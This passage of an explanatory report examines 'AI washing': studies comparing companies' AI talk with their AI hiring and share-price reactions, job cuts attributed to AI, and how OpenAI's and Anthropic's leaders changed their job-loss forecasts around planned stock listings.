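"Walk" is the percentage of a company's employees who do AI work, according to the job descriptions in their CVs. The average was 0.39% and the standard deviation was 1.23 percentage points, or about 120 people at a company with 10,000 employees. Li's headline results compare the effect of one standard deviation of talk, about three mentions, with that of one standard deviation of walk.

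Walk seems to capture real work. In the July version, a company whose walk rose by one standard deviation filed roughly 25% more AI patents in the next quarter, while a company whose talk rose by the same amount filed about 3% fewer.

### Whether hiring follows talk

Companies that talk more about AI also employ more AI staff later, but much of this is because large, well-funded companies do more of both. To remove such lasting differences, Li compared each company with itself at other times. On average, when a retailer talked about AI more than it usually did, it did not have more AI staff than usual at any point in the next two years.

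When Li split the July sample at 2019, talk about AI predicted later hiring within a company in the earlier years but not in the later ones. Perhaps AI was a specialist subject until then, and companies mentioned it only when they had something to report.

The July version counted talk about a company's current AI work. A company that truthfully describes its 50 existing AI engineers has no need to hire more, so Li's method could wrongly count its talk as empty. The poster instead counts talk about plans, which later hiring can confirm or contradict, and the result is the same. It also counts 246 cases between 2016 and mid-2022 in which a company discussed its AI plans and then hired no AI staff for two years. Smaller companies with less capital were more likely to do this, and the cases were concentrated in manufacturing.

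A missing hire doesn't prove that a manager lied, because the company may have cancelled the project or retrained its own programmers, who never updated their CVs. Some companies hire AI staff but say little about it. In a wider sample of 2,094 companies that Li used in July, about half employed AI staff at some point, but little more than a third ever talked about AI projects of their own. Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, calls this AI hushing and asks whether competition from technologically similar rivals leads companies to overstate their AI investment or keep quiet about it.

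Written filings show a smaller gap between talk about AI and use of it. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) collected about 33,000 reports that S&P 500 companies filed with the US market regulator between 2017 and 2025. A language model classified the 26,279 passages that mentioned AI, and Karasan corrected its estimates using 1,000 passages that a person had reviewed. From 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, AI passages per 100 filings rose 6.3-fold, while passages describing AI already in use rose 3.3-fold, so the share describing actual use fell from 26% to 13%.

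Companies were reporting more real use of AI than before, along with even more general discussion of it. Karasan points out that motives can't be determined from text alone, and that a passage that doesn't describe current use may describe a genuine risk or investment. Lawyers add many of the warnings in such filings, so some of the growth in general discussion probably isn't meant to impress investors.

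### How share prices respond

To isolate the effect of an announcement, economists calculate the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that market-wide movements don't explain. If the market rises by 1% and a company's shares rise by 1.5%, the simplest version of the abnormal return is 0.5%.

The poster reports that one standard deviation more talk goes with an abnormal return of 0.2% over the three days around the earnings announcement. The gain then reverses, and the shares end up 1.9% behind within a year. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a gain of about $20 million in three days and a shortfall of about $190 million within a year. One standard deviation more walk has no immediate effect but goes with a 9.3% gain over twelve months.

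The two versions of the study agree on the broad pattern but differ in important details.

| | July 2025 text | January 2026 poster |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as talk | Current AI work | Planned AI work |
| Three-day gain from talk | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Talk after about a year | Gain persists, unless the company hires no AI staff | Loss of 1.9% |
| Walk after about a year | Gain of about 25% | Gain of 9.3% |
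| Test around share offerings | Not included | Included |

The estimated gain from walk fell by almost two-thirds between versions of the study, so the newer estimate may also change. It is also larger than most companies could expect to achieve. A company's share of AI staff changes slowly, so little variation in walk remains once Li controls for fixed differences between companies. A typical change is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which would go with a gain of about 2.4%. The study also doesn't prove that hiring caused the gain. A company with good prospects can afford AI engineers, and its shares would probably have risen without them.

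The July tables match each price reaction with talk from the previous quarter, so the short-term effect of talk is hard to explain as investors responding to the call they had just heard.

The July finding that investors eventually punish empty talk could also have an innocent explanation. Li labelled talk as empty if the company employed no AI staff in the following four quarters. A furniture maker might announce an AI project in January, then cancel it after losing its biggest customer in March. Its shares would fall because of the lost customer, but it would appear in the data as a company punished for empty talk.

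Professional investors seem to care about the difference between talk and walk. Li identified 98 mutual fund and exchange-traded fund portfolios that focus on AI companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in walk brought a company about 0.28 more of these funds as shareholders, compared with an average of 0.83. The same increase in talk brought 0.05 more, and none if the company did not go on to hire AI staff.

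### Two tests of motive

Li proposes that managers keep talking about AI, even if doing so costs shareholders money within a year, because they care more about today's share price than next year's. Li tests this in two ways.

The test of pay uses delta, the amount by which a chief executive's wealth changes when the share price rises by 1%. A chief executive with $50 million of shares has a delta of $500,000. Investors cared much more about AI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so talking about it became a new way for executives to raise the share price. The July version compares the fifth of companies whose chief executives had the highest deltas with the fifth whose chief executives had the lowest. Before the release, the amount of AI talk in the two groups had moved in parallel. Afterwards, it rose by about 0.9 standard deviations more at the high-delta companies, or two to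 three extra mentions in a 5,000-word presentation, and the difference became clear after two quarters. AI hiring at the high-delta companies rose by at most 0.07 standard deviations more.

This suggests that money affects what executives say, since Li's calculations also allow for differences between industries in each quarter. But chief executives with high deltas differ from others in ways besides pay. Many are founders, who may get more excited about new technology. The data end in mid-2024, and some companies may have needed longer to hire. The test also can't distinguish executives who knowingly exaggerate from those whose incentives lead them to believe their own claims.

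Delta is also an imperfect measure of the motive Li has in mind. The chief executive with $50 million of shares gains $100,000 when talk lifts the price by 0.2%, but loses $950,000 over the year if she keeps all her shares and the price falls by 1.9%. She profits from the talk only if she can sell soon or if a bonus depends on the price in the meantime. A high delta might discourage such talk by an executive who has to hold her shares for years.

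The other test avoids this difficulty by looking at companies that are about to sell shares themselves. Li examined earnings calls in the week before a seasoned equity offering, in which a listed company sells new shares. On those calls managers talked about AI much more, without employing more AI staff, and investors rewarded the talk about seven times as much as at other times. If that means a price rise of 1.4% instead of 0.2%, a company selling $1 billion of shares would raise an extra $14 million instead of $2 million. If the price later falls, the company keeps the money and the buyers of the new shares take the loss.

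The result is surprising if investors know about the offering. In the biased-speaker model, listeners discount a claim more when the speaker has more to gain from it, so talk just before a share sale should move the price less. But investors may not know that a sale is coming, since companies often announce offerings only a day or so before pricing them.

A company might also sell shares because it has an AI project to pay for. It would then discuss the project on the call and hire staff after the money arrived, so a lack of hiring at the time of the call would mean little. Li could check this by following hiring for two years after each offering, but the poster doesn't report such a check or the number of offerings. This is the study's most interesting result for anyone who suspects that companies promote AI to raise money, but it has the least published detail.

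### Evidence from China and the central banks

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, a March 2026 preprint by Wen and Guo, looks for the same pattern in about 2,300 Chinese companies between 2018 and mid-2025. It measures companies' talk about AI partly by using a model that can read images to compare the charts in their presentations with the surrounding text. The model gave a high exaggeration score where grand claims about AI appeared beside generic illustrations. The measure of action combines the quality of a company's patents, its spending on software and data, and the share of its pay that goes to research staff.

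As in Li's study, talk about AI did not predict later action within the same company. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk went with slightly less action. One standard deviation more talk came with an abnormal return of about 1.3% in the days around an earnings announcement, roughly six times Li's figure. Over 180 days, the companies that Wen and Guo flagged as AI washers lost about 7% per standard deviation of talk. These companies had been unusually enthusiastic about blockchain and the metaverse in earlier years without building much of a business in either, which makes it less likely that they meant what they said about AI and later changed their plans.

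The size of these effects is doubtful. Wen and Guo give inconsistent descriptions of the periods over which they measured returns, and much of their measure of what companies did covers research in general, not AI. They also identify AI washers by companies' investment in the four quarters after the talk, so a company that runs into trouble in that time can look like a washer. Li's July version has the same problem.

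The conference paper *Speculation in the Age of AI* likewise finds that, for the first three quarters after the disclosure, investors overvalue companies whose talk about AI exceeds their AI efforts.

*Research in Commotion* (Soto, 2025), a paper by an economist at the US Federal Reserve, distinguishes detailed talk about AI from empty talk. Soto converted each answer on an earnings call into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same for summaries of the most-cited computer science papers of the previous three years. Answers scored higher the closer their lists were to those of the papers, which indicated that the company was talking about AI more like researchers do. An executive who explained how the company had trained a language model on its own film archive would score higher than one who promised to "leverage AI".

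Soto covered 4,589 companies, including technology companies, from 2004 onwards. A one standard deviation increase in research-like talk was associated with a 0.24% abnormal return the next day. The number of times managers said "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" did not predict returns. If investors ignore buzzwords, they are less gullible than Li's results suggest, although Li also tried to filter out the emptiest talk.

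In Soto's data, capital spending grew about 1% faster from the quarter after a rise in research-like talk, and the effect lasted about a year. Productivity and employment did not change, even three years later. Li's companies talked about AI without hiring AI staff, but both findings may be true because a company can respond to AI by buying servers. A technology company is more likely to do so than a furniture maker.

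The 0.24% share-price gain in Soto's study was no longer detectable after 60 to 90 days. This is weak evidence that the gain reversed, because share prices can easily move by 10% in three months for other reasons, which would hide a lasting gain that small.

Ca' Zorzi, Manu and Lopardo (2025) of the European Central Bank studied S&P 500 companies from 2014 to 2023 in *Verba volant, transcripta manent*. When a company's exposure to generative AI, as measured from its earnings calls, was one percentage point higher, its shares returned 0.26% more over the quarter than would otherwise be expected. After ChatGPT's release, the effect raised prices by an average of 2.4% a quarter. Forecasts of the companies' earnings improved only modestly, so investors were mostly paying more for each dollar of expected profit. The higher prices may have been justified if the profits lay beyond the period the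 forecasts covered. But the sample includes the technology companies that led the 2023 rally, some of which talked about AI because customers were already buying it.

### Whether investors still reward AI talk

By 2026 it was less clear that mentioning AI helped a company's share price. The financial data company FactSet compares S&P 500 companies that mention AI on their earnings calls with those that don't. Shares in companies that mentioned it on their calls for the third quarter of 2025 had risen 13.9% on average since the start of that year, against 5.7% for the others. For the next round of calls, FactSet (2026) found that shares in companies that mentioned AI had risen less than the others, by 1.5% against 5.6% between the end of December and 10 March.

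The lead returned in the spring, with shares in companies that mentioned AI on their first-quarter calls up 12.7% on average since the end of March, against 2.6% for the others. But FactSet also reported medians, which a few very large gains can't distort. Since the end of December, the median company that mentioned AI had gained 5.5%, against 6.2% for the median company that didn't. A small group of companies, probably including suppliers of chips and data centres, must therefore account for the higher average. Most of these price changes also came before the calls, so they can't be a response to what managers said.

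Investors had meanwhile begun to worry about which companies AI would hurt. Bloomberg's *AI disruption is dominating conference calls as investors dump stocks* (2026) reported in February that mentions of AI disruption on calls had almost doubled in a quarter. CBRE, a property-services company, had just announced higher profits than analysts expected when its chief executive said that AI might reduce demand for offices in the long term. Its shares fell 20% in two days. Investors were selling shares in many service companies that week, so the remark probably doesn't explain the whole fall, but a drop that large could discourage other executives from speaking frankly.

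Many companies that adopt AI have a different incentive from frontier labs. A lab gains if investors expect AI to do most office work soon, while a company that rents out offices or sells software to office workers loses. Such a company benefits from presenting AI as a helpful tool it has already mastered. Bloomberg found executives doing this at several companies, including the travel company Expedia and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis.

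Li's findings are therefore difficult to apply to frontier labs. Anthropic employs many AI researchers and has made very large spending commitments, so comparing what it says about AI with what it does would show no gap. If its executives exaggerate, they do so about when AI will be able to do other people's jobs, and neither CVs nor patents would reveal that. The studies of adopters do support one part of the case against the labs, that talk about AI can raise a share price before anyone has checked whether it is true.

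### Allbirds

An extreme recent example of AI talk came from Allbirds, a shoe company whose woollen trainers were popular in Silicon Valley. It was worth about $4 billion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2021. By spring 2026 it was worth about $20 million and had agreed to sell its brand and shoe business for $39 million. In April it announced that it would become an AI company called NewBird AI, raise $50 million, and buy AI chips to rent out. Its shares rose by more than 500% in a day.

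The company had no record in computing, and $50 million is very little in that business. The four hyperscalers together spend that much on capital investment roughly every half hour. Yet the announcement added more than $100 million to the company's value, over twice what it hoped to raise.

This may not have been AI washing. Allbirds said that it was starting from nothing, and anyone could later check whether it had bought the chips. The rise in its share price doesn't prove that investors believed in the plan, either. A few thousand traders can multiply the share price of a company worth $20 million, and many of the buyers were probably hoping to sell the same day.

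Something similar happened during the internet boom. Soto cites a 2001 study by Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, which found that companies that changed their names to include ".com" or something like it had an abnormal return of 74% over the ten days around the announcement. Companies with little internet business gained about as much as the others. In December 2017 a drinks company, Long Island Iced Tea, renamed itself Long Blockchain and its shares almost tripled in a day. Nasdaq delisted it a few months later. These cases show that some investors will pay for a fashionable label, but they are a poor guide to how investors judge a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, which many professionals study full-time.

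### Job cuts credited to AI

A company that blames job cuts on falling sales or on hiring too many people during the pandemic admits to a problem or a mistake. Saying that AI now does the work makes the same cuts suggest lower costs and modern management. Companies that sell AI products have an extra reason to give this explanation, because they can present the cuts as proof that their products work.

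Resume.org, a website that helps people write CVs, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers around the end of 2025. In the survey, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because this was received better than citing financial trouble. Only 9% said that AI had fully replaced any roles. The evidence is fairly weak, because this was an online survey and Resume.org gains publicity from striking results. A company that emphasises AI also may not be inventing its role, since it may have several true reasons and mention the most flattering one.

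Employers attributed only about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million US job cuts announced in 2025, or under 5%, to AI, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts announced layoffs. The count relies on the reasons companies gave, so it could include cuts that had little to do with AI and miss AI-related cuts that companies preferred not to explain.

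Layoff notices in New York State allow a comparison between what companies say publicly about AI and what they report officially. Since March 2025, the state's mass-layoff form has included a checkbox for employers to say whether automation played a part. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, though they included Amazon, whose managers had discussed AI when announcing job cuts. Perhaps AI played no direct part. But a company may also leave the box blank to avoid questions from regulators and unions, so a blank box doesn't prove that the public explanation was false.

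In October 2025 Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts in a message that called AI the most transformative technology since the internet. But days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were about the company's culture and not really about money or AI, at least not yet.

Share prices don't reliably rise when companies give these explanations. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its more than 10,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited AI, its shares rose by more than 15% the next day. But Block also published its results and a better profit forecast the evening it announced the cuts, and it had roughly tripled its staff since 2019, so investors may have welcomed the savings whatever the reason. Goldman Sachs analysts found in late 2025 that, across a broader group of companies, shares fell by about 2% on average after recent layoff announcements,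 even when companies gave reassuring reasons such as restructuring. The analysts suspected that investors didn't believe those reasons. If so, claiming that AI caused a cut may do more for an executive's reputation than for the share price.

Customer service offers the best-documented examples of AI replacing workers, because companies can count how many enquiries AI handles. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. By mid-2025 its chief executive had admitted that the company had "gone too far". According to Law360, the quality of service had fallen and Klarna began to rehire selectively. The company listed in New York that September, and its shares rose by about 15% on the first day. The chief executive still planned to reduce the workforce to below 2,000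 by 2030, mainly by not replacing people who left. AI did replace some work at Klarna, but less than the company first claimed, and Klarna made that claim while preparing to sell shares.

Other companies' claims vary in how well the evidence supports them. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells those agents, so outside evidence would be useful. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer-service jobs in 2025 after introducing an AI voice system, then apologised and reversed the decision when the system failed to reduce the workload as expected. At IBM, AI replaced the work of a few hundred people in human resources, but total employment rose because the company hired more programmers and salespeople.

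AI can also eliminate jobs by taking an employer's customers. Chegg, an American homework-help company, lost many of its customers to ChatGPT, and Soto notes that its shares had fallen by 99% since 2021. It cut 22% of its staff in May 2025 and another 45% that October, blaming AI and a fall in visitors from Google. This is some of the most convincing evidence that AI has caused job losses, because the explanation made Chegg look worse.

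Many employers seem to be cutting jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide in December 2025 for Harvard Business Review. About 60% said their organisations had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. An executive who cuts jobs in 2026 because the head of an AI lab predicts that AI will do the work by 2028 may be sincere. But the statistics still count the cut as a job lost to AI, and the lab can cite it as evidence for its forecast.

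## What AI executives said about jobs before and after planning to go public

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both softened their forecasts of job losses in May 2026. By 8 June, their companies had both filed confidentially to go public. The two men speak in public often, which makes them good subjects for comparing a person's statements before and after a change in financial stake.

| Date | What they said | Financing and listing plans |
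|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | Amodei: AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | |
| June 2025 | Altman: "A lot of jobs will go away" | |
| 26 January 2026 | Amodei: AI will disrupt half of those jobs in one to five years | |
| March 2026 | | OpenAI raises $122bn |
| 5 May 2026 | Amodei: people will do the part of a job that AI can't, and that part will grow | |
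| 26 May 2026 | Altman: "pretty wrong" about social and economic effects | |
| 1 June 2026 | | Anthropic, recently valued at $965bn, files confidentially |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic: AI that builds its successor could come sooner than institutions are ready for | |
| 8 June 2026 | | OpenAI announces its own confidential filing |
| Later in June 2026 | Amodei: "decent possibility" of lasting job losses | Reports that OpenAI may wait until 2027 |
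| 12 September 2026 | Amodei, then Altman: the industry must slow down | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 |
| 26 October 2026 | | Anthropic files its prospectus publicly |
| 19 November 2026 | | Anthropic lists |

The filing dates don't show when the companies began planning to go public. A prospectus takes months to write, so Amodei may already have had a listing in mind when he wrote his January essay. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in late 2025 that the company wasn't pursuing a listing, so its planning probably started later.

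### How the job forecasts softened

In his January essay, Amodei wrote that the economy might not recover from AI as it had from earlier inventions, because AI was acting as a "general labor substitute for humans". He expected an "unusually painful" shock (Financial Express, *Anthropic CEO predicts 50% entry-level jobs will be gone in 1-5 years*, 2026).

On 5 May, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York, he changed his emphasis. Sitting beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". According to Lichtenberg's report, he expected that 10% to expand until it filled people's working time and made them about ten times as productive.

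The tenfold figure follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much faster a whole task gets when one part of it speeds up. If AI takes over a share p of a job and does it s times as fast as a person, the worker's output is multiplied by:

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If p is 90% and the AI's part takes no time, the answer is 10. If the AI is only ten times as fast as a person and the worker has to wait for it, the answer is 5.3.

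Whether people keep their jobs then depends on how much more customers buy. Amodei cited the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that total coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. If a law firm's lawyers become ten times as productive, the firm needs the same number only if clients want ten times as much legal work. If clients want three times as much, it needs 30% of them.

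Amodei did not commit to either outcome. He added almost immediately that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that the strain could produce "this big disruption". He offered a reason for hope and left out the numbers, but he didn't withdraw the warning.

Altman went further on 26 May, when he spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference. He said that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to Commonwealth Bank's *We try to think out loud* (2026). He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and Carrier Management (2026) quotes him as saying that his intuitions on this "were just off". He partly based this on his own experience of letting AI answer his emails and Slack messages, then going back to writing them himself because he cared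 about the people at the other end. That experience is weak evidence about the job prospects of junior analysts.

Altman also had less to take back than Amodei. On the podcast quoted in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026), he said "A lot of jobs will go away," but added that people had always found new things to do and that he didn't believe they would ever run out of them. He didn't say in that passage what share of jobs would go or when. Rogelberg nevertheless treats his 2025 comments as a prophecy of mass job losses.

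### What the companies said about capability

Neither company became more cautious about what AI can do. The week Amodei spoke in New York, his co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, Axios reported. Altman told the Australian conference that the models were "incredibly smart" but that business adoption was "still very early".

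Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June, three days after its confidential filing. In the post, Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems as of May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They also described a test in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

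Clark and Favaro wrote that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Clark and Favaro thought that figure was somewhat high too.

Clark and Favaro also wrote in their post that even if AI stopped improving, a 100-person company could increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one. Amodei had described the same tenfold gain in May, so the same ratio supported both a reassuring remark about jobs and an impressive claim about capability. If AI labs keep becoming more efficient, Clark and Favaro thought, 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Customers would then have to buy 100 or 1,000 times as much for everyone to keep their jobs.

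Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that some observers suspected Anthropic of timing the post to stir up excitement before its listing. But Clark had made his forecast a month earlier, and the company's research institute had published an agenda on the same subject that week. The post also called for the world to have the option to pause AI development, an odd request from a company promoting its growth to investors. Anthropic would pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries did the same, and Nolan thought such an agreement unlikely. She also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise never to train a model without guaranteeing in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

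### Amodei's June essay

Amodei returned to job losses later in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He cites the 4 June post in a footnote, so he must have published the essay after Anthropic's confidential filing. He wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and that such losses might be intrinsic to the technology. In another footnote, he warned that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox, the theory he had found encouraging in May.

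This counts against the simplest version of the story, in which planning to go public made Amodei more reassuring. He also denied that he was trying to be a "prophet of doom" and rejected the popular industry view that AI needs better marketing. He wrote that people worry about AI because they correctly see that its risks are real.

However, he no longer attached numbers to his forecast of job losses, while he continued to put dates on AI's capabilities.

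| Amodei in 2026 | Capability | Job losses |
|---|---|---|
| January | AI "more capable than everyone" in one to two years | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disrupted in one to five years |
| June | "Powerful AI" likely if current trends last another year or two | "Decent possibility" of significant, lasting losses |
| September | AI able to lead a swarm that takes over the internet in six to 12 months | "Serious economic disruption" |

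Anthropic published a policy framework on jobs alongside the June essay. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) writes that AI may displace some workers, "though we cannot say how much", and sets out what governments should do if unemployment is about 5%, about 10%, or worse. Amodei had presented 10% as the lower end of his forecast in 2025, but in the framework it is one of several scenarios, with no date.

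The framework includes a commitment that could hurt Anthropic's sales. If disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, as in the 10% scenario, the company would support government rules and incentives to manage how quickly firms displace workers. Anthropic insists that the rules apply to every company, which would protect it from losing customers to rivals. But firms that had to keep their staff would presumably buy less AI, so this would be a strange commitment to make purely to please investors.

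### The argument that the audience changed

The professional investors who fund a private AI lab gain if AI does much of the work that companies now pay people to do. A lab about to list also has to consider ordinary savers, many of whom work in offices, and customers who don't want to alarm their staff. It needs to avoid political interference, and Anthropic planned to list close to the midterm elections. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* links the softer language about jobs to the expected listings and to growing public hostility towards AI. Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast about communications, told Axios that AI executives were increasingly addressing several audiences at once. "It's part fundraising," he said.

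The hypothetical lab from earlier gains $91 billion in valuation if its chief executive persuades investors to move ten percentage points of probability from a ten-year wait to a three-year one. If a forecast of mass unemployment also made the government more likely to take a third of the lab's profits, the forecast would have to raise that chance by about 24 percentage points to cancel the gain. A chief executive who could convince investors only by predicting mass unemployment might therefore think it worth the political risk. But evidence about capability, such as the figures on Claude's coding, can also convince investors, and they can work out for themselves what it means for wages, so the lab would lose almost nothing by leaving out the job losses.

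The occasions fit the argument fairly well. Amodei and Altman were most reassuring at events run by or for banks. In the same week as Altman's conference, Chris Olah, another Anthropic co-founder, told an AI ethics conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Amodei wrote his harsher June essay mainly for policymakers. But these are only four statements, and even sincere speakers choose their emphasis to suit their audience.

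A hostile public would have been a problem for Anthropic even if it had stayed private. Lichtenberg suggested in May that Amodei might have found it useful to sound more optimistic because the company was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon and faced difficult regulatory questions. He also acknowledged that Amodei might simply have changed his mind.

### The explanation the executives give

Altman's explanation is that the job losses he expected hadn't happened, and labour-market data broadly supported this. Rogelberg cited Yale Budget Lab research that found no significant change in how long people in highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed.

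This explanation also accounts for why claims about jobs softened while claims about capability did not. Someone whose technical predictions had come true but whose employment predictions had not should keep making technical predictions and tone down the ones about employment. Altman could therefore have given the same speech in Sydney whether he was being honest or calculating.

This explanation works less well for Amodei, because his 2025 forecast allowed up to five years. Suppose he had given the forecast a 50% chance of being right and thought that, if it was, the losses were equally likely to become visible at any time in the five years. After a year without them, he should have lowered his estimate to 44%, which is hardly enough of a change to justify a new theory of work. But 44% may be too high, since unemployment would probably need to start rising well before 2030 to reach 20% by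 then.

Amodei may also have softened his tone when he did because of new arguments. He credited his May remarks to two economists, Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who had recently argued that automation could increase demand for workers. Altman's change of tone three weeks later could have had similar causes, but the companies were also preparing to list at the time.

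The two explanations predict different behavior if office jobs do start to disappear. An executive who softened his claims because of the evidence should return to his earlier warnings, even though his company now has public shareholders. One who softened them to please a wider audience would have more reason to keep quiet.

### OpenAI postpones its listing

OpenAI announced its confidential filing on 8 June but wrote that a listing might "be a while". By the end of the month, the New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027, mainly because Altman wanted a valuation of at least $1 trillion. According to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), OpenAI's advisers had warned about volatile markets and the fall in SpaceX's share price after its own listing. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest backers, fell 13% in a day.

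In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", though she left open an earlier date if business kept improving. She said the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it some flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). The Indian Express put the round at $110 billion.

In September, Altman gave a different reason, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Safety was topical because a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were behaving irresponsibly. But OpenAI had been moving towards 2027 for almost three months for reasons to do with its valuation, so safety may have confirmed the decision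 but is unlikely to fully explain it.

The delay could in principle help test whether the prospect of listing had made Altman more reassuring about jobs. If it had, he should have felt freer to repeat his old warnings about jobs once the prospect receded. But his September warnings were about catastrophic risk, not office jobs. He called it unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade". OpenAI had also only postponed its listing, so Altman still had public investors to think about.

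### The calls to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. According to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought that even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risks. Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day.

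At first, saying this a few weeks before selling shares seems costly. The hypothetical lab would lose $171 billion of its value if its profits began after four years instead of three. If investors had expected a real slowdown, they should have paid less for Anthropic.

But the essay also told investors that AI was progressing faster than ever, and there was no guarantee that the slowdown would happen. Anthropic committed to one of the three steps Amodei proposed, giving outside evaluators the same access to its systems as its employees have. The other two needed agreement among rival labs or between governments, including authoritarian ones (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, said that the labs "need to walk the talk" and doubted that they would stop developing models (Das,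 *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*, 2026).

Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. In September it was aiming to launch days before the November midterm elections, according to Business Today's *2026 public debut* (2026), but its shares started trading on 19 November. The company was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion when its draft prospectus circulated among investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. That was twice its valuation in the last private round. The offer price in November implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, less than the company had sought but still more than 50% above the private valuation.

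Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called the direction of Amodei's proposal "correct", although his lab's parent company, Alphabet, has been publicly listed for more than 20 years. His support makes it less likely that the labs' leaders called for a slowdown only because some of them were planning to sell shares. They could still have had commercial motives, since an agreed slowdown could save the leading labs money or keep rivals from catching up.

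### Executives who were not planning a listing

To find out whether plans to go public caused Altman and Amodei to soften their claims about jobs, we need to know what similar people whose companies had no such plans said over the same period. If they softened their claims just as much, something else was probably responsible, such as the employment data or the public's mood.

David Solomon, who runs Goldman Sachs, is the clearest early doubter of the warnings. He has argued since at least late 2025 that the United States creates new jobs when technology disrupts old ones. In a New York Times article in spring 2026, he pointed out that civilian employment had grown by 145% since 1962. He isn't neutral, because Goldman led the sale of Anthropic's shares and a calmer public would make them easier to sell, but he took this position months before Anthropic filed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has also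 maintained that AI won't reduce the number of jobs. In January, *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast* (Kahn, 2026) reported that business leaders at the World Economic Forum already expected slower job losses than Amodei did.

These executives show that the milder view was common well before May, so Altman and Amodei may have come to agree with it rather than invented it for investors. But they can't show whether planning to go public makes executives soften their forecasts, because they had no alarming forecasts to withdraw. Mustafa Suleyman is a more useful comparison because Microsoft has been public since 1986, so he had no upcoming listing to consider. In February 2026 he gave an even shorter timeline for automating office work than Amodei had, although more than three years had passed since ChatGPT's release without mass job losses. Still, one executive can't represent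 everyone who isn't planning to go public, and he was talking about AI doing tasks, while Altman and Amodei had been talking about people losing jobs.

Investors who became more optimistic are a poor comparison for a different reason. Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, told Axios that he didn't believe "all the jobs are going to go away". He owns shares in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, so he had a financial interest in all three listings, though he didn't run any of the companies. Marc Andreessen, whom Axios also mentions, had argued in 2023 that AI wouldn't cause mass unemployment, so he had few pessimistic claims to soften.

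The most useful comparison may be among Anthropic's own leaders. Amodei, Clark and Olah hold roughly equal stakes, so all three stood to gain from the same listing. In May, Amodei talked about people becoming ten times as productive, Clark predicted that AI would soon train its successors, and Olah warned of very large job losses. If the listing gave Anthropic's leaders a reason to play down the threat to jobs, Olah had the same reason as Amodei, but he gave his warning about a week before the company filed.

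## What AI companies say under legal liability and outside review

Investors can sue over a false prospectus, while a wrong forecast on a podcast has few consequences for the speaker. Anthropic's listing makes it possible to compare what its executives say in the two settings. In the same weeks, outside researchers published findings from the company's internal data on how fast its models were improving.

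### What US law punishes

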